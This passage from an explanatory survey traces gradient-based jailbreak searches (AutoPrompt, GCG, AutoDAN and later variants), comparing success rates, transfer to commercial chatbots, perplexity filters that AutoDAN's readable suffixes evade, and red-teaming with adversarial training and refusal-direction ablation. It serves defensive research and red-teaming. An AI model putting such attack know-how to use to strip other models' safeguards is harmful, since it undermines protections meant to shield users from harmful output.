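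Across the 19 open models on which Mazeika and colleagues ran all three searches, UAT succeeded 30.8% of the time, AutoPrompt 43.7% and GCG 54.3%. These averages overstate the attacks' effect, because some of the models comply with harmful requests anyway. With no attack, requests succeeded about 29% of the time on the same models. UAT therefore added almost nothing, as did PEZ and GBDA, and AutoPrompt added a little over half as much as GCG.

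The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 complied with only 0.8% of plain requests. UAT raised that rate to 4.5%, AutoPrompt to 15.3% and GCG to 32.5%. AutoPrompt's suffixes lowered compliance on Orca 2, whose fine-tuning did not specifically address safety. The 7-billion-parameter version complied with 39.0% of plain requests and 34.8% of those with a suffix. A meaningless suffix may confuse a model that would have answered anyway.

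On HarmBench, a single GCG suffix optimised over several requests succeeded only 21% of the time on this Llama-2 model, which is another reason to doubt the 84%. The methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but the size of GCG's advantage depends heavily on the requests, the budget and the judge.

### Forcing random tokens

In the more recent *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents invent attack algorithms, and implemented 33 published methods as starting material and for comparison. The benchmark gave each method a fixed amount of computation to find 15 trigger tokens that would make a model output ten tokens picked at random from its vocabulary. This task involves no requests or refusals, and because a random target has no meaning to exploit, it measures how well a method optimises. The researchers also removed most jailbreak-specific parts of the methods, such as penalties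 for refusals.

The table gives the mean loss on five open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, for targets the agents had not seen (lower is better). The last row shows one of two agent-designed methods that tied for the best average.

| Search | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| UAT | 12.01 | 8.12 | 8.99 | 4.73 | 7.29 | 8.23 |
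| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 3.69 | 4.89 | 2.05 | 2.44 | 3.43 |
| Agent-designed | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, so GCG, though much better than AutoPrompt, was usually still far from forcing the string. AutoPrompt has a worse average than UAT only because of the two Gemma models. On the other three, it beats both UAT and ARCA. Carlini and colleagues had left AutoPrompt's trigger search out of their tests because they considered ARCA better in all cases, but on this task ARCA is better only on the Gemma models. AutoPrompt might have beaten ARCA on Vicuna in their tests, though given the margins here, that would hardly have changed their conclusion.

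AutoPrompt finished 20th of 33. All 13 methods below it are newer, but several were missing parts they depend on for jailbreaking, so their low rank doesn't mean they are worse attacks.

The methods that are best at forcing a model to output random tokens also seem to work well in realistic attacks. The researchers tried the agents' algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The best algorithm made the model output the attacker's chosen word in every test, while the best published method did so in 82% of tests after automatic tuning.

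The agent-designed method in the table builds on ADC rather than GCG. ADC starts with a blend of tokens at each position and gradually narrows it to one, so the best-performing search on this benchmark is no longer of AutoPrompt's type. However, *Claudini* also reports a separate contest against an OpenAI safety classifier, in which the agents' best algorithms recombined variants of GCG.

### What later variants change

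Most of GCG's successors keep its loop of shortlisting, testing and swapping tokens. Some change the target or add a refusal penalty to the loss. Others start from a suffix that worked on an easier request, smooth the gradient over successive steps, or use a small model to screen candidates. Xiao and colleagues run several short searches and continue only the promising ones.

Another change takes GCG's departure from AutoPrompt further by swapping tokens at several positions in one step. A version of this averages a loss of 3.88 in Claudini's benchmark, compared with 4.43 for GCG. Its inventors call their full method I-GCG, but the I-GCG in the table above is another group's method, which rescales the gradient inside the model.

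The attack's success also depends on where the trigger tokens are placed. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised them to go before the request, where the 2019 triggers went, and compared the results with suffixes. The prefix succeeded more often on Qwen-2.5 (60% against 45%), but the suffix succeeded more often on Mistral, another open model (94% against 71%).

The change in *TAO-Attack* bears most directly on AutoPrompt, because it concerns the gradient ranking that GCG inherited. The usual score mixes two things: how well a swap lines up with the direction that lowers the loss, and how far away the new token is. A distant token can score highly even though it lies well off that direction. Xu and colleagues therefore first rank candidates by direction alone. If **g** is the gradient of the loss and **d** is the difference between the new embedding and the current one, they compute

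$$\cos\theta = \frac{-\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

and keep the tokens with the highest values. Only within that set do they favour larger predicted reductions in the loss.

*Claudini* tested this selection rule without the rest of the attack, and the rule reached a lower loss than GCG on all five models, averaging 3.26. This is good evidence that the ranking step, which had barely changed since HotFlip, was limiting these searches.

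### Does GCG descend from AutoPrompt?

Recent papers on jailbreaks often leave AutoPrompt out of the history. Xiao and colleagues trace GCG to the universal triggers of 2019, while *TAO-Attack* starts its account of optimisation attacks with GCG. Zou and colleagues include AutoPrompt, tracing GCG back through ARCA and AutoPrompt to HotFlip.

There is a good case for the 2019 version because its trigger search was already an attack and tested several candidates per step, an improvement that Zou and colleagues credit to AutoPrompt.

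AutoPrompt contributed a simpler loop, without the beam search. In 2023, Zou and colleagues created GCG by removing this loop's restriction to one position. The idea of the attack is better traced to the 2019 triggers, but GCG modified AutoPrompt's algorithm.

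## Whether searched strings transfer, can be detected and help red teams

AutoPrompt and GCG both need a model's weights, and an attacker who has the weights has simpler options. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that such an attacker could fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, which would make a suffix unnecessary. The search is therefore a threat mainly if strings found on an open model also work on models whose weights are secret.

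### Triggers and prompts on other models

Wallace and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in 2019, with mixed results. For natural language inference, they averaged the gradients of two models to find single words to put in front of the second sentence, then tried those words on a third model that the search had not used. Each of the five best words cut the third model's accuracy on entailment from 90.9% to about 1% or less, a slightly larger drop than on the two models used in the search.

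They traced this to the training data. All three models had learned from the same sentence pairs, in which some words appear mostly in contradictions. The trigger words were among them, so any model that had learned to treat them as a sign of contradiction would make the same mistake.

Triggers for reading comprehension transferred less well. One made the attacked model give a chosen answer to 46.7% of "where" questions, but it worked less than 10% of the time on three other models. The trigger for "why" questions worked better on one of the other models (49.7%) than on the original (31.6%). Deleting some of its tokens raised the 49.7% to 72.9%, although every deletion weakened the attack on the original model. The search had apparently fitted some of the tokens to peculiarities of the original model.

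AutoPrompt's own prompts also lose accuracy on models other than the one used to find them. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) searched for LAMA prompts on one model and tested them on others, using 15 models from 2020 or earlier. They also tried a mixed search, using BERT's gradient to generate candidates and T5, a Google model of a different type, to select among them.

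| Model tested | Handwritten prompts | Found on the same model | Found on BERT (base) | Found on BERT and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 34.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 41.1% |
| BERT (large) | 35.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 26.4% | 39.6% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-2 (medium) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| T5 (large) | 28.2% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 22.0% | 32.6% | 26.9% | 29.5% |

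Prompts found using BERT beat handwritten ones on average, even on models that weren't used in the search. But a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would also score 26.9%, so the transferred prompts may carry little more than the bias toward common answers that Zhong and colleagues found in the originals.

The mixed search transferred better, and on T5 its prompts beat the ones found on T5 alone. This improvement depended on the choice of models, and the average fell to 16.0% when T5 proposed the candidates and GPT-2 chose among them. The prompts from the successful pair also contained more real English words than those from either model alone.

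### GCG suffixes on the commercial models of 2023

Zou and colleagues likewise searched on several models at once. They optimised two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models and two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 new requests to five commercial models from 2023.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
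|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of the suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row gives the best-known figures. It counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes works, meaning the three above or all three joined together. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker might achieve, but only the joined suffix came close to 86.6% by itself. It reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 and did worse than the shorter suffixes on GPT-4. The attack had even more chances to succeed on PaLM-2. Because that model's replies varied from run to run, Zou and colleagues checked eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

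They also found that a longer search can hurt transfer. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the run and then declined, while the loss on the open models kept falling slowly. This looks like the overfitting that Wallace and colleagues saw in their reading-comprehension triggers.

### Suffixes that did not transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the GCG search on the same combinations of open models, running it three times for each, and tested the suffixes on 13 open chat models from 2023 and early 2024. They measured how much the suffixes increased harmful replies compared with sending the request alone, and counted any decrease as zero.

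The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Google's Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta the average increase in harmful replies was zero. Searching directly on these more resistant kinds of model didn't produce suffixes that transferred either. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. The effect was sometimes tiny even on the model used for the search. On the larger Llama-2, three suffixes raised harmful replies by an average of 4 percentage points.

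Llama-2, Gemma and Starling had all gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Meade and colleagues contrast them with models trained for safety only by imitating example replies. Imitation-trained models can look safe on plain requests, with one giving harmful replies to only 2.1% of them across five sets and another to 4.8%. But GCG found working suffixes for these models in fewer steps than for the preference-optimised ones, and most of those suffixes also worked on new kinds of request.

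### What could reconcile the results

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argue that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none can exist. Their results also varied a lot between runs. Two of the three suffixes they optimised jointly on both Llama-2 models got no harmful replies from either. With that much variation, a paper that reports its best suffixes will report very different results from one that averages over every run.

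The kind of safety training explains part of the pattern on open models, but it can't explain the result for GPT-3.5, which had also gone through preference optimisation. Shared training data may matter more there. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, so it is in part a copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues suggest this explanation and propose testing it on similar copies of other models. They found that suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies transferred better than their other suffixes, but they report this as an average over several commercial models, so it doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

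Similarity between models also appears to matter for image jailbreaks. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* reports partial transfer only between nearly identical models, such as two checkpoints from one training run. But close similarity can't fully explain transfer between text models, since the searched strings also worked on Claude 1 and PaLM-2, and neither is known to be closely related to Vicuna.

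The rule for counting successes also changes the rates. Zou and colleagues' automatic check counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a rambling or useless reply can pass as harmful. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) labelled 600 replies by hand for *AutoDAN* and found that such checks overestimated success by 10% on Vicuna, 15% on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4. Meade and colleagues used a safety classifier instead.

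Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, isolated this effect by applying eight published rules to the same replies. They ran GCG on Llama-2 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024) and collected 520 replies from each. A human annotator counted 4.2% of the Llama-2 replies and 5.0% of the Llama-3 replies as successes, while the automatic rules gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable and another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, partly because the second flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. For a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

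The choice of rule can multiply a low rate several times and reverse a close comparison. But it changed these rates by only a few percentage points, far too little to explain why earlier tests found GCG succeeding on more than half of requests to Llama-2. That gap probably comes from how the researchers ran the attack.

### Why the strings look like nonsense

Neither search rewards readable text, and almost all token sequences are unreadable, so nonsense is the expected result. It is harder to explain why a model trained on ordinary text responds so strongly to these strings.

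Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, ran AutoPrompt on two of Meta's 2022 OPT models and compared the resulting prompts with handwritten ones for LAMA facts. On the larger model, AutoPrompt's prompts were more accurate (46.1% against 28.8%) but had a perplexity of about 30,000, against 400 for the handwritten prompts. A perplexity of 400 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 400 equally likely ones.

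The two kinds of prompt also activated different parts of the network. Kervadec and colleagues measured the overlap between the internal units that different prompts activated, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same kind scored between 33 and 66, while prompts of different kinds scored between 13 and 26, even for the same task. They suggest that only natural prompts engage the parts of the model that actually process language, but call this evidence preliminary.

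They call it a paradox that nonsense prompts outperform English ones. LAMA may partly explain this. One of their prompts, for the continent a place belongs to, contains "Antarctica", the most common answer for that relation in LAMA, so it may work the same way as the "bishop" prompt.

Other studies also find recognisable pieces in the strings. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) examined 20-token inputs that make chat models output a given text, and found that about two of the tokens came from the target text. Inputs that produced Wikipedia passages often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", even though the passages did not. The order of the tokens was more predictable than in random strings but less predictable than in English. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their suffixes contained a fragmentary request in plain English for roughly the kind of opening the search was meant to produce.

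*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that searched prompts consist mostly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in the training data. A small set of the model's internal activations was enough to distinguish these prompts from natural text. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes that GPT-2 treats a trigger as if it were meaningful text, since the trigger's internal representation is close to that of the text it was optimised to produce. This could fit with Kervadec and colleagues' results if a trigger reaches a similar representation by a different route, but none of these studies tested the two ideas together.

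### Perplexity filters and readable attacks

High perplexity makes searched strings easy to spot. A perplexity filter runs a language model over the user's prompt *X* and averages how improbable each token was, given the tokens before it:

$$\log \text{perplexity}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The filter flags a prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain request in Zou and colleagues' collection. A long, ordinary request can hide a short string of nonsense in the average, so they also tested a version that checks ten tokens at a time.

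On five open models from 2023, the windowed filter caught every GCG suffix, and the simpler filter missed 1% on only one model. When Jain and colleagues also optimized GCG's suffixes for low perplexity, the search had difficulty meeting both goals, and the attack's success rate soon fell to that of plain requests.

False alarms are a bigger problem. On ordinary instructions, the simple filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with rates ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. If ten in every 10,000 prompts carried a GCG suffix, a filter that caught all ten and flagged 8.9% of the rest would raise about 900 alarms, of which roughly 1% would be real. Jain and colleagues conclude that blocking every flagged prompt would be unacceptable, but that a flag could usefully trigger a further check, such as having another model paraphrase the prompt.

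Later in 2023, Zhu and colleagues presented AutoDAN, a search that optimises for readability as well as for the attack. Like AutoPrompt, it uses a gradient to shortlist candidates and forward passes to choose among them, but it writes the text from left to right. They tested it against a filter that flagged 10% of normal user prompts. The table gives the results on Vicuna for requests not used in the search.

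| Search | Suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| GCG with a readability penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The median perplexity of normal user prompts was 126, so AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than most normal prompts. The filter would have had to flag over 90% of normal prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. A perplexity filter is therefore a good defence against the original GCG but not against gradient search in general.

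AutoDAN's strings also transferred better than GCG's. When Zhu and colleagues searched on Vicuna alone and tested on the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, AutoDAN succeeded 66.1% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 29.4% on GPT-4, compared with 16.7% and 0.0% for GCG. These rates probably include some of the overcounting they had measured, and GCG transfers better when it searches on several models. Still, the gap is large and consistent with Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding that the more portable prompts contained more English words. Readable text may depend less on the peculiarities of the model used in the search.

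### Gradient search in red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. A developer has its own model's weights, so it can run a gradient search directly and doesn't have to rely on transfer.

The main automated alternative is to have a language model write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one model write test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. Because the questions were in ordinary English, they also showed how the chatbot might fail with real users, which a string of rare nouns and punctuation can't do. In later methods of this kind, such as PAIR and TAP (both 2023), the attacking model uses the target's replies to revise its prompts and needs no access to the target's weights.

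The approach that finds the most faults varies by model. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues tested attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. GCG succeeded on about a third of requests, PAIR on about 9%, and human-written jailbreaks on less than 1%. The order changed on a model they had trained to withstand GCG.

Their training method, R2D2, is a form of adversarial training, which attacks a model during training and teaches it to respond properly. A full GCG run takes hundreds of thousands of forward passes, too many to repeat at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of suffixes and improves a few at a time with a handful of GCG steps against the latest version of the model. The training then makes the agreeable opening less likely and a refusal more likely.

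GCG succeeded on only about 6% of requests to the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, but PAIR succeeded on about half and TAP on about 60%. A red team that used only GCG would have rated this model much safer than Llama-2, even though it was much easier to break with attacks in plain English.

More recent evidence also favours using several kinds of attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a particular defence, by automated search or by people, got past most of the published defences they tested. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), Cakar, Guan and Kehe found that larger models resisted suffix attacks when the search had limited computation.

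Refusal-direction ablation now gives developers a more direct way than GCG to learn what a model could do if its refusals failed. It removes the component of the model's internal activations most closely tied to refusing. Wan and colleagues also tested this method, and by all eight of their rules its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's on the same models. However, it doesn't test what an outsider could achieve by typing, since a user of a chat service can't edit the model's activations.

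Gradient search can still work despite the low success rates for GCG in these 2026 papers, since the best agent-designed algorithm in *Claudini* defeated a model trained to resist attack. A model that withstands GCG today may have faced too weak a search, as Vicuna had in 2023.
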